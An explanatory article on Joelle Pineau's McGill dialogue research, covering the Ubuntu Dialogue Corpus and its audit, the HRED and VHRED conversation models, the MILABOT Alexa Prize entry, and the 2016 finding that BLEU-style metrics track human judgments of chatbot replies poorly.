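# Joelle Pineau's dialogue research at McGill: the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, hierarchical models and the evaluation of chatbots

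## The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus and learning conversation from chat logs

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person by voice or text. Between 2015 and 2017, Joelle Pineau's group at McGill University in Montreal and colleagues at the Université de Montréal tried to build such systems by training neural networks on records of people talking to each other. The group released a public collection of almost a million technical-support chats, trained some of the first neural dialogue models on it, and then faced the problem of judging whether a chatbot's replies were good. Ryan Lowe, Iulian Serban, Nissan Pow, Michael Noseworthy and others led the papers. Pineau is still a professor at McGill and is now Chief AI Officer at the Canadian company Cohere, according to the University of Ottawa's 2026 biography, *Joëlle Pineau*. Before that she led Meta's Fundamental AI Research team.

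Most dialogue systems before 2015 worked by filling in fields. A restaurant-booking system, for example, had slots for cuisine, price and area, and it asked questions until it had a value for each. One component turned the user's sentence into a structured form, another kept track of the slot values, a third chose what to do next and a fourth put that decision into words. Engineers defined the slots beforehand and usually trained the components separately. This approach suits tasks such as looking up bus times, but it is much less suited to unstructured dialogue, meaning conversation with no predefined set of goals or fields, because nobody can list the slots in advance.

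In *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) attributed the slow progress on unstructured dialogue to a lack of data. Computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation had improved greatly with neural networks whose basic designs were many years old. They credited these gains to large public datasets, more computing power and better training methods, and dialogue research had no comparable datasets. The Dialogue State Tracking Challenge, a series of slot-filling competitions, had supplied 15,000 conversations about bus rides in its first edition and 3,000 about restaurants in its second. Other researchers had collected far more from Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo, but as far as Lowe and colleagues knew, they had not made the data public. The exchanges were also short. In one Twitter collection of 1.3 million conversations, 69% had only two messages.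 Later in 2015, Serban, Lowe and colleagues catalogued the existing datasets in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*.

The networks that the group wanted to train start from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and training adjusts the numbers so that words with similar uses end up with similar lists. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a text one word vector at a time and keeps a running summary, its hidden state. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the incoming word:

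h_t = f(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t)

Here x_t is the word vector at step t, h_t is the hidden state, the two W's are tables of learned numbers and f is a simple nonlinear function. After the last word, the hidden state summarizes the whole text. In practice, a plain RNN has trouble with long texts because the error signal that drives learning shrinks or explodes as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with gates that control what the network keeps, overwrites and outputs at each step, which lets the signal persist over many more steps.

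A system with such a summary of the conversation can either pick its reply from existing human utterances, as a retrieval model does, or compose a new reply word by word, as a generative model does.

### From chat room to two-person dialogues

Ubuntu is a free operating system based on Linux, and many of its users get help in public channels on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), where everyone in a channel sees every message. The logs go back to 2004. Typically a newcomer describes a problem and someone more experienced answers, starting the message with the newcomer's username because as many as 20 conversations may be going on in the channel at once. Pineau's group wanted hundreds of thousands of two-person conversations on practical subjects, with several turns each. It could extract them automatically because users named the person they were addressing.

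The program first splits each message into a time, a sender, a recipient and the text. To find the recipient, it compares the message's first word with a dictionary of usernames from that day and the days before. Some people pick names like "the" or "stop", so the program ignores matches with very common English words. If it finds no match, it treats the message as a possible opening question and leaves the recipient blank.

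Next it looks for first responses, meaning messages that name somebody from the recent conversation. For each one, it takes the named person's most recent message as the initial question, provided that message was sent within the previous three minutes. It discards questions that nobody answered, conversations with fewer than three turns, and conversations of more than five utterances in which one person contributes over 80% of them.

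That misses some messages, because people stop typing each other's names once they are well into a conversation. If a user talks to no one else during the conversation, the program includes all of that user's unaddressed messages.

The paper illustrates the rule with an exchange about RAID, a way of combining several disks into one storage system. A user called dell asks whether he can move his drives, and two people, cucho and RC, tell him no. RC then remarks, without naming anyone, that this is the problem with RAID. RC has spoken only to dell, so the program adds the remark to their dialogue and joins it to RC's earlier messages as one turn. But dell is talking to two people, and the program can't determine which of them his "ok" and "lol" are for, so it discards those messages. The result is two dialogues that open with the same question. In one, dell agrees with RC, and in the other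 he tells cucho that he could buy an enclosure and copy the files over USB.

These rules extracted 930,000 dialogues from the logs, with 7.1 million utterances and about 100 million words. The average dialogue has 7.71 turns, and the median one lasts six minutes. Lowe and colleagues knew the rules had some side effects. Questions with several answerers appear several times, and two people who talk again days later end up in a single dialogue, because the program ignores time once a conversation has started. They thought such cases rare enough to tolerate, and they wanted plausible conversations, not exact reconstructions. After looking through the data, they judged the rules good enough but acknowledged that someone might check this more formally.

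### Picking the true reply from a list

Pineau's team did not train a generative model on the corpus in the 2015 paper, although that was an obvious use for it. This was partly because they doubted that the algorithms of the day would produce good replies, and partly because they had no reliable way to score them. Machine translation metrics such as BLEU count the words a reply shares with the one a person actually gave, and a sensible reply may share none. Human judges cost too much to use routinely.

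So the group set its models a different task, next-utterance classification. The model is given the conversation so far, called the context, and a list of candidate replies. One candidate is the reply that came next, and the others are picked at random from other conversations. The score is Recall@k, the share of cases in which the true reply is among the model's top k choices. With ten candidates, guessing gives a Recall@1 of 10% and a Recall@5 of 50%. No manual labelling is needed because the log already contains the right answer, and a longer list makes the task harder. If the list included every utterance ever recorded, choosing a reply would come close to generating one. The group hypothesised that progress on selection would eventually carry over to generation.

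The group's retrieval model, which later papers call the Dual Encoder, runs one network over the context and an identical copy over the candidate reply. This gives two vectors, c and r. It then computes the probability that r is the true next reply:

p = σ(cᵀMr + b)

M is a square table of learned numbers and b is a single learned number. One can read Mr as a prediction of the context, given the reply. Its dot product with c measures how well the prediction fits the real context, and the sigmoid function σ converts the result into a probability. For training, the group treated every utterance from the third onwards as a true reply to what came before it, so a ten-utterance dialogue gave eight examples. They then added an equal number of random false replies. At test time, the model scores each candidate separately and ranks them.

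A baseline was TF-IDF, a standard technique from document search. It weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in the whole corpus, then picks the reply whose weighted words best match those of the context. It does not account for word order or meaning.

| Method (2015, first version of the corpus) | Recall@1, 2 candidates | Recall@1, 10 candidates | Recall@2, 10 candidates | Recall@5, 10 candidates |
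|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 65.9% | 41.0% | 54.5% | 70.8% |
| Dual Encoder with RNN | 76.8% | 40.3% | 54.7% | 81.9% |
| Dual Encoder with LSTM | 87.8% | 60.4% | 74.5% | 92.6% |

The LSTM won on every measure. The plain RNN did no better than word matching at putting the true reply first among ten, which the authors attributed to its trouble with long contexts. (The two networks also differed in size, with 50 units in the RNN and 200 in the LSTM, after separate tuning of each.)

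The LSTM's Recall@1 also rose with more training data, which the authors took as confirmation that a large corpus matters. Lowe, Pow and colleagues noted in *Training End-to-End Dialogue Systems with the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (2017) that the largest training set in that experiment held 120,000 dialogues. That is about an eighth of the corpus, so the result supports collecting over a hundred thousand conversations more directly than collecting a million.

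### How well people do

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) put the same kind of question to 145 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and to eight computer science students from their own institution who knew Ubuntu's vocabulary. The questions came from Ubuntu chats, film dialogue and Twitter. Each had five candidate answers, so random guessing would score 20%.

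| Recall@1, 5 candidates | Ubuntu | Films | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 52.9% | 65.9% | 74.1% |
| Dual Encoder | 66.2% | 50.6% | 66.9% |
| Lab experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 88.4% |

The Ubuntu figure for crowd workers covers the 135 who said they knew little or nothing about the system. On Ubuntu, the model scored 13 points above them and nearly 18 below the lab experts. On films and Twitter, it scored below both the crowd workers and the experts. The authors concluded that people could do the task and that models could still improve at it.

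Expertise may not fully explain the lab group's lead. Ten crowd workers who claimed to know Ubuntu well scored 52.0%, no better than the rest. The lab group took about 50% longer over the survey and also did better on films and tweets, where knowing Ubuntu is no help, so some of its lead probably comes from trying harder. The group also had only eight people. The 95% interval around their Ubuntu score is plus or minus 8.1 points, and the calculation treats every answer as independent, even though each expert answered many questions. The experts probably are better than the crowd workers at the Ubuntu questions, but the size of the gap is a rough estimate.

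The authors acknowledged a weakness in the task, which is that a reply from another conversation may also be a good one. This will happen in a channel where many problems might call for the same advice, such as "try reinstalling it", and the scoring counts choosing such a reply as a mistake.

The 2017 paper gives some idea of how often this happens. Three graduate students reviewed 100 randomly chosen errors of the LSTM Dual Encoder, this time with ten candidates per question. They thought the model's choice suited the conversation better than the real reply in 14 cases, was somewhat reasonable in another 37, and was unreasonable in the remaining 49. They rated 19 of the questions effectively impossible because the true reply was unrelated to the context or too short and generic to identify, so neither people nor models could be expected to get a perfect score. But they judged that most people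 could have answered 60 of the 100 correctly.

The most common failure, in 45 cases, was missing a connection in meaning between the context and the reply. In one example, a user asked how to move programs and their dependencies automatically, and the true reply said that he had been "doing it manually". A person would infer that the same user was explaining his situation, but the model gave that reply a probability of 0.04 and gave 0.97 to a remark about a login screen. In 11 of the 45 cases, the true reply repeated a key word from the context and the model overlooked it, a mistake TF-IDF might well have avoided. Another 20 errors came from losing track of who was speaking, such as choosing a helper's line for the person who needed help. In 18 cases the model lacked technical knowledge, such as the fact that Ubuntu's "locate" command finds files.

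### Repairs and a harsher audit

By then the group had moved to a second version of the corpus, which Rudolf Kadlec and Martin Schmid of IBM Watson in Prague helped make. Lowe's website marks the first version as outdated. The main change was to split the conversations by date. Training conversations start before late April 2012, validation conversations between then and 7 August, and test conversations between 7 August and 1 December. In 2015 the group had picked test conversations at random, so dell's question about his drives could appear in the training data with cucho's answer and in the test data with RC's. Splitting by date is also closer to real use, where a system learns from the past and answers new questions.

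Version 2 also lengthened the contexts. The old sampling formula capped the context at three utterances or fewer in about half of its draws. The new formula gives equal probability to every length from two utterances up to everything before the last turn.

On the new data, with ten candidates, the LSTM Dual Encoder reached a Recall@1 of 55.2%, compared with 48.8% for TF-IDF, a word-matching method, and 37.9% for the RNN. The authors warn against comparing scores across versions, but the LSTM's lead over TF-IDF within each version shrank from 19 points to six. Other groups soon did better, and the 2017 paper lists an ensemble by Kadlec and colleagues at 68.3%.

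The same paper also tested whether a model's skill at selecting replies could indicate its skill at generating them. HRED, the group's hierarchical generative model, picked the true reply only 21.5% of the time, but it beat the Dual Encoder on two of three measures of how close a reply's topic was to that of the real one. Lowe and colleagues therefore advised against using the selection task to compare retrieval models with generative ones, since only the retrieval models are trained for it.

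The extraction rules still lacked the formal check that the 2015 paper had left open. Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and IBM, provided it in *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (2018). They labelled 77,563 chat messages by hand, almost all from the Ubuntu channel, linking each message to the one or ones it answered. This took about 240 hours, plus 15 more to settle disagreements. They then ran the McGill group's rules on the same logs and compared the results with their own labels.

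Only 10.8% of the extracted conversations matched a real one exactly. This is a very strict test, and even the annotators, working separately, scored only 49.5 out of 100 on a similar measure. It is also stricter than next-utterance classification needs, because a model that sees only the opening of a conversation is unaffected if the end is missing. Counting conversations with correct openings as correct raises the figure to 20%. Another 58% lacked messages, 3% contained messages from other conversations and 19% had both faults. In 47% of all the extracted conversations, the first message was not the true start, which matters because the first message usually states the problem.

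Kummerfeld and colleagues traced the errors to the assumptions behind the rules. The three-minute limit was mostly sound, since 94.8% of first answers arrived in time. The rule for filling holes assumes that if a user addresses only one person, the user's unaddressed messages belong to that conversation as well, but this was true only 52.2% of the time. Of the opening messages that got any answer, 37.7% were answered by several people. The team also inspected 20 dialogues that lasted more than 24 hours and found all of them wrong, along with 17 of 20 that lasted between 12 and 24 hours.

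To test how this affected the models, the team used a neural network trained on its own annotations to extract a new set of conversations from the full logs, then trained the Dual Encoder separately on the new and old sets. On the new conversations, the model scored 63% after training on the new set and 57% after training on the old one, although the old one had nine times as many conversations. On the old conversations, it scored 61% with old training data and 45% with new. The model did better on each test when trained on the matching set, so the experiment shows that the two sets differ in content, but not which is better for training. A stronger model, ESIM, beat the Dual Encoder in all four combinations. Rankings of models on the McGill corpus therefore look fairly dependable, but the claim that those models learned from accurate records of human conversation does not.

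The corpus had more than 315 citations by the time of the audit. Later work on separating tangled chats used the hand-labelled data, which *Online Conversation Disentanglement with Pointer Networks* (2020) describes as the largest dataset available for the task. The seventh and eighth Dialog System Technology Challenges also used it. The raw logs have become training text for general language models. The open research group EleutherAI included Ubuntu IRC logs in the Pile, its 2020 pretraining dataset, and they are also in the Common Pile, an openly licensed collection released in 2025.

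## The hierarchical encoder-decoder and its successors

HRED, the generative model that did poorly at picking replies from a list, began as a tool for search engines. In *A Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder-Decoder for Generative Context-Aware Query Suggestion*, Sordoni, Bengio and colleagues (2015) designed it to predict a person's next web search from all the searches before it. For example, if someone types "cleveland gallery" and then "lake erie art", the model suggests "cleveland indian art". A system that used only the latest query would not have had the word "cleveland" to draw on. The model composes each suggestion word by word, so it can suggest queries that don't appear in the training logs.

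The hierarchical encoder-decoder extends the encoder-decoder, a pair of RNNs already used for translation. One network reads a text into a vector, and the other generates a new text from that vector. A pair that maps only one query to the next loses everything earlier in the session, so Sordoni and colleagues added a third network that runs over the sequence of queries. Serban, Sordoni, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Joelle Pineau then applied the design to conversation in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (2015). They treated a dialogue as a sequence of utterances, and each utterance as a sequence of words.

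### How HRED reads a conversation

One test example comes from a film script. A character says "yeah, okay", another replies "well, I guess I'll be going now", and the model has to supply the third line.

The encoder network reads the first line word by word, and its last hidden state becomes the vector for that utterance. The context network uses this vector to compute its own state, which summarizes the conversation so far. Starting from that state, the decoder network gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming first in the second line, then repeats this for each following word until a marker ends the utterance. Training adjusts the networks to make the words of the real second line more probable. The encoder then reads the second line, the context network updates its state, and the decoder predicts the third line, for which the model produced "I'll see you tomorrow" where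 the script has "yeah".

The probability of a whole dialogue is the product of the probabilities of its words:

P(U_1, …, U_M) = ∏_m ∏_n P(w_{m,n} | w_{m,1}, …, w_{m,n−1}, U_1, …, U_{m−1})

U_m is the m-th utterance and w_{m,n} is its n-th word. Each word depends on the words before it in the same utterance and on all earlier utterances. The same formula holds for a plain RNN that reads the conversation as one long string, so the two models differ only in how they retain information from earlier utterances.

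Serban and colleagues expected the hierarchy to help for two reasons. The context network could represent common ground, the topics and concepts that the speakers share. It also takes one step per turn, whereas a plain RNN takes one per word, so the training signal passes back through fewer steps between utterances and is less likely to fade.

### More data or a better design

To test this, the group built a dataset called MovieTriples from the scripts of 614 films. In each triple, one character speaks, a second replies and the first speaks again. The training set has 196,308 triples, which average 53 words and punctuation marks. The group assigned whole films to training, validation or testing to guard against overlap, a precaution that the first Ubuntu corpus lacked.

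They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N_W) Σ log P(U_1, U_2, U_3))

The sum runs over all the triples, and N_W is the total number of words. A perplexity of 36 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing evenly among 36 words. Lower perplexity is better. Guessing evenly among the 10,000 words in the MovieTriples vocabulary would give a perplexity of 10,000.

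The group first trained some of the models on SubTle, a collection of 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from film subtitles, and then continued training them on MovieTriples. They also tried a bidirectional HRED, whose encoder reads each utterance forwards and backwards so that it is less likely to lose information from the start of a long one.

| Model | Perplexity, whole triple | Perplexity, third turn only |
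|---|---|---|
| Best model based on counts of short word sequences | 53.30 | 53.34 |
| Plain RNN | 35.63 | 35.30 |
| HRED | 36.59 | 36.26 |
| Plain RNN, pretrained | 27.09 | 26.67 |
| HRED, pretrained | 27.14 | 26.60 |
| Bidirectional HRED, pretrained | 26.81 | 26.31 |

Without pretraining, HRED did slightly worse than the plain RNN, which the authors attributed to overfitting on a small dataset. Pretraining improved both models by about nine points and brought them level, though some of HRED's improvement may come from size, since the pretrained version was also a larger network. The best change of architecture, making HRED bidirectional, put it 0.28 points ahead of the plain RNN, about a thirtieth of the gain from the extra data. The paper concludes that a hierarchical model can outperform baseline neural networks, but the evidence is a very small margin.

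The researchers acknowledged that architecture had mattered less than pretraining. They noted that MovieTriples is small for a language dataset, and they expected the gap between architectures to widen with more data and longer dialogues. This was reasonable, because a context network has little to encode in a three-turn conversation, but the experiment could not test it.

### "I don't know"

A model like HRED assigns probabilities to possible replies, and there are several ways to generate a reply from them. To approximate the single most probable reply, the group used beam search, which builds up several likely replies in parallel and keeps the best ones at each word. Some results were sensible, like "I'll see you tomorrow", but most were generic, like "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". The plain RNN behaved the same way. Other researchers had hinted at the problem, but Serban and colleagues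 believed they were the first to discuss it in detail.

They offered three explanations. Conversation allows so many replies that the models may have had only enough data to learn the most frequent ones. Most tokens in the scripts are punctuation marks and pronouns, and because training weights every token equally, these influence it more than the words that carry the topic. Finally, two lines of context may be too little to suggest a specific reply.

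The problem did not occur when the group sampled replies, drawing each word at random according to its probability. Those replies contained many topical words and often stayed on the subject. For example, a model might give "I don't know" a probability of 1% and spread the other 99% over thousands of specific replies, none above 0.1%. A search for the most probable reply would return "I don't know" every time, while sampling would return it about once in a hundred. So the models had learned more about conversation than their most probable replies showed. The group went back to beam search in its next paper, however, because sampled replies tend to be worse and the added randomness would have made a human study much more expensive.

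Serban and colleagues also declined to use measures such as BLEU, which compare a model's replies with the real ones. They reasoned that if most of the model's replies are generic, such measures will mainly reward getting the number of pronouns and punctuation marks right. They saw no reason to think the scores would track how appropriate a reply was. In 2016 the group tested this suspicion by asking people to rate replies from HRED and other systems.

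### VHRED: one random choice per turn

In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) traced the dull replies to the fact that HRED's only random step is choosing each next word. A person answering a question first decides what to say and then finds the words, but HRED has no separate step for deciding what to say. Its hidden state has to predict the next word and also keep the rest of the sentence coherent, and training favours predicting the next word.

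VHRED adds a random vector, z, which the model draws once per turn before writing the reply. The vector comes from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the network computes from the conversation so far. The decoder receives z along with the context network's state. The authors expected z to represent high-level decisions such as the topic or sentiment of the reply.

This makes training harder, because the exact probability of a reply is now an average over every possible z, which nobody can compute. The group used a standard workaround, the variational lower bound. It brings in a second distribution, Q, which has access to the real reply during training and proposes values of z that would explain it:

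log P(U_1, …, U_N) ≥ Σ_n ( E_Q[log P(U_n | z_n, U_1, …, U_{n−1})] − KL[Q(z_n | U_1, …, U_n) ‖ P(z_n | U_1, …, U_{n−1})] )

The first term is high when the decoder can predict the real reply from z and the context. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes Q the more it differs from the distribution based on the context alone. This matters because in real use the model has no reply to look at and must draw z from that distribution.

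Such training can fail because the decoder can already predict words fairly well from the words before them. It can then ignore z, which reduces the penalty to zero. The group borrowed two techniques to prevent this. They multiplied the penalty by a weight that rose from zero to one over the first 60,000 training batches on Twitter data and 75,000 on the Ubuntu corpus, which gave the decoder time to start using z. They also removed a random 25% of the words fed to the decoder, so that it could rely less on them.

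In the human study, crowd workers saw a Twitter conversation with two candidate replies and picked the more appropriate one, or neither. Short conversations had at least 20 words and long ones at least 80. The baselines were a plain LSTM, HRED and TF-IDF retrieval.

| VHRED against | Short contexts: wins / losses / ties | Long contexts: wins / losses / ties |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 32.3% / 42.5% / 25.2% | 41.9% / 36.8% / 21.3% |
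| HRED | 42.0% / 31.9% / 26.2% | 41.5% / 29.4% / 29.1% |
| TF-IDF | 51.6% / 17.9% / 30.4% | 47.9% / 11.7% / 40.3% |

VHRED won every comparison except the one against the LSTM on short contexts. The researchers attributed this loss to the LSTM's safe, generic replies, which suit many conversations but make them boring. In one example that fits, a user asked what was happening in Toronto. VHRED answered "nothing much. just chillin. what's good with you?", while both the LSTM and HRED produced "something" followed by a row of exclamation marks. But the averages support this explanation only modestly. On Twitter, the LSTM's replies were nearly as long as VHRED's (11.2 words against 12.3) and carried almost as much information per word. The LSTM's replies were much shorter on Ubuntu, but the group did no human study there.

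The workers never compared HRED with the LSTM directly, but their other comparisons suggest that they would have preferred the plain LSTM. On long contexts, VHRED beat HRED by a wider margin than it beat the LSTM, and on short ones it beat HRED but lost to the LSTM. The random vector therefore probably improved VHRED's responses more than the hierarchy did.

### The Alexa Prize

VHRED later supplied the encoder for ADEM, the group's learned metric, and was also part of MILABOT, the Montreal entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize. Amazon announced the contest in September 2016, and university teams built bots that made small talk with the public through its Alexa voice assistant. The goal was a bot that could hold a 20-minute conversation, which the organizers expected to take several years to achieve (*Conversational AI*, 2018). *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues,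 2017) describes MILABOT and lists Pineau and Bengio as the last two authors.

MILABOT had 22 response models, including templates, a question-answering service, web search and two Dual Encoders. Six of the models used VHRED to score replies retrieved from sources such as Reddit and film subtitles, not to write new ones. Only one neural network composed text word by word, and it produced only follow-up questions.

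The main problem was choosing among the candidate replies. A few took priority, such as the answer to "What is your name?". For the rest, a neural network trained on nearly 200,000 crowd ratings of how appropriate replies were scored each candidate using 1,458 features of the reply and the conversation. A good reply can still stall a conversation, so the group also tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its choices. One version, Q-learning, was trained on simulated conversations. Predicting a user's words would have been as hard as the original problem, so the simulator predicted only the next message's type, its sentiment and whether it was generic, then picked a recorded conversation that matched.

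Alexa users rated their conversations from 1 to 5. In the first test, in the summer of 2017, the Q-learning version averaged 3.15, while five alternatives scored between 2.74 and 2.86. The average was 2.92 for all semi-final teams and 3.31 for the finalists. The paper's abstract and conclusion emphasize this success, but it did not last. In the second test, the same version scored 2.92, against 3.06 for a rival that had learned from real users' scores. In the third, it scored 3.06 against the rival's 3.03. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggested that the users had changed, with fewer children as the school year began and higher expectations of the bots. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since each version received only about 200 ratings in the first test.

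### Back to a single sequence

HRED had many successors. Lan, Mao and colleagues compared six hierarchical models with two flat ones, which read all the turns as one sequence, in *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog* (2020). They trained all eight under the same settings on four datasets. Nearly all the hierarchical models did worse than the better of the two flat ones. On a collection of everyday conversations, HRED scored 58.8 on one learned metric, VHRED 60.6 and the better flat model 64.2.

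The exception was a hierarchical model with word-level attention. At each step, attention gives the decoder a weighted average of the input, with more weight on the relevant parts. HRED compresses each utterance into a single vector, so details can be lost before decoding starts. In one example, a video description included the words "another man walks up", and the model had to answer how many people were in the video. HRED answered one. Adding attention to individual words changed the answer to two and raised HRED's score on the everyday conversations to 66.4. Lan and colleagues used only automatic scores, but their results suggest that compression was a bigger problem than the hierarchy itself.

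The field nevertheless adopted flat models, specifically transformers. Attention lets each word draw directly on any earlier word, so information no longer has to pass through a long chain of hidden states. That removes one of the two original reasons for a hierarchy. Lan and colleagues cite DialoGPT and Meena as early transformer chatbots, and today's large language models also process a conversation as one sequence with markers between the turns. Much of these models' ability comes from pretraining on huge amounts of text, which is consistent with the MovieTriples result.

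A model with access to every turn may still use them poorly. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the full instruction at once. Giving the same pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the splitting itself explained little of the drop. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts and then relied on it too heavily. For GPT-4o, repeating all the pieces at the end of the conversation raised the score from 59.1 to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces together at the start, so its own earlier answers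 probably interfered.

Newer models still have some of this trouble. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who added details, changed their minds and switched tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems and from 86% to 80% on a coding benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on the same coding benchmark. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, though the automated judge lacked some evidence from earlier turns, which may have affected the scores.

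Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they misread what users want, not because they lack the ability to do the tasks. A training experiment is consistent with this. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained fairly small models to respond to a request spread over many turns as if they had received it all at once. This brought the models to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance.

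## The 2016 study of automatic scores for chatbots

Serban and colleagues had declined to score HRED by comparing its replies with the real ones, but many other chatbot researchers scored their models this way. They did so because a team may want to compare dozens of versions of a model and can't pay people to rate them all. Translation researchers had the same problem and had used the word-matching metric BLEU since 2002. By 2010, according to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026), BLEU had effectively become the standard for translation papers, and a similar metric, ROUGE, the standard for summarization papers.

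Dialogue researchers borrowed both methods and metrics from machine translation. In 2011, Alan Ritter and colleagues used translation software to generate replies to tweets and scored the results with BLEU as well as with human judges. Teams working with neural networks kept using BLEU, but nobody thoroughly checked whether it suited conversation until the 2016 paper *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. Chia-Wei Liu, Lowe, Serban and Noseworthy contributed equally to the paper, and Pineau was its last author.

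They had reason for doubt, because a conversation can go in many more directions than a translation. A sentence has fairly few good translations, so a good one will probably share words with the reference. In the paper's example, someone suggests seeing a movie, and the real reply declines and proposes doing something active. A chatbot reply that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing shares no words with the real one, so its BLEU score is zero. Translation researchers can reduce the problem by commissioning several reference translations, but a chat log contains only one reply per context.

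Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that the metrics also leave out the context. If the question had been about good recent movies, a suggestion to do something active would no longer make sense, but its score against the same reference would not change.

### How the metrics work

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each length n, it computes a precision, the share of the candidate reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

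p_n = Σ_g min(c(g), r(g)) / Σ_g c(g)

Here g runs over the n-grams of the candidate, and c(g) and r(g) are the number of times g occurs in the candidate and in the reference. (The formula printed in the 2016 paper divides by the n-grams of the reference. This is probably a slip, since the paper calls the result a precision.) BLEU-N then combines the precisions for all lengths up to N:

BLEU-N = BP · exp((1/N) Σ_n log p_n)

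The brevity penalty, BP, stops very short replies from getting high scores. It is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − reference length / candidate length). To score a whole test set, BLEU adds up the counts for all the replies before dividing.

Suppose a helper in the Ubuntu channel wrote "just restart the server" and a chatbot proposes "never restart the server". Three of the chatbot's four words match the helper's, as do two of its three word pairs, so its BLEU-2 is √(3/4 × 2/3), or about 0.71. The reply "Try rebooting it" gives nearly the same advice as the helper but scores 0.

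BLEU-4, the most common version, also gives "never restart the server" a score of 0, because the reply's only four-word sequence has no match and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Software therefore often adds a small constant to the counts, a method called smoothing.

METEOR, another translation metric, pairs up the words of the two texts, counting synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word as matches. It then combines the share of the candidate's words that have a partner with the share of the reference's words that do. ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE in the study, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "never restart the server", that series is the last three words.

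The study also tested three embedding-based metrics, which compare word vectors, so related words can raise the score. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

- Embedding average takes the mean of the word vectors in each reply and compares the two means.
- Vector extrema, from a 2014 paper that Pineau co-wrote, takes the most extreme value in each position of the word vectors instead of the mean. Common words tend to have less extreme values, so this gives more weight to informative ones.
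- Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other reply and averages the similarities, in both directions.

### Comparing the scores with human ratings

The group recruited 25 volunteers from its computer science department. For each of two datasets, Twitter and Ubuntu, the volunteers saw 20 contexts with five replies each. One reply was a random utterance from the test set, one came from TF-IDF retrieval, one from the Dual Encoder, one from HRED and one from a human writer. The volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers removed the true reply from the collection that the retrieval models searched, since a deployed system would not have it.

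The group measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. They dropped two volunteers whose kappa with the others was below 0.2. The median kappa for the remaining 23 was about 0.55, which is moderate agreement.

They then computed two correlations between the metrics and the ratings. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line:

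r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Here x_i is the metric's score for reply i, y_i is its human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only whether the metric and the human raters put the replies in a similar order.

| Spearman correlation with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
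|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Twitter, only BLEU-2, BLEU-3, BLEU-4 and the embedding-based metrics had statistically significant Spearman correlations, and these were weak. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. The researchers suggested that good Ubuntu replies depend on specific technical words that the models rarely produce, and that the range of possible replies may be wider. The raters, split at random into two groups, agreed almost perfectly on both datasets, so the task itself was not too vague. (The paper also gives a Pearson correlation of exactly 1.0 between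 the two groups. This must be a mistake or a rounding artefact, because a perfect straight line would make the Spearman correlation 1 as well.)

On Twitter, only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one in a billion. The rest had no four-word match, and their tiny scores came from smoothing, which preserved some information about shorter matches. Spearman correlation depends only on how the scores rank, so these tiny scores were enough to produce a correlation of 0.34. The Pearson correlation, which also depends on the size of the scores, was only 0.14. Liu and colleagues described BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 as noisy versions of BLEU-2.

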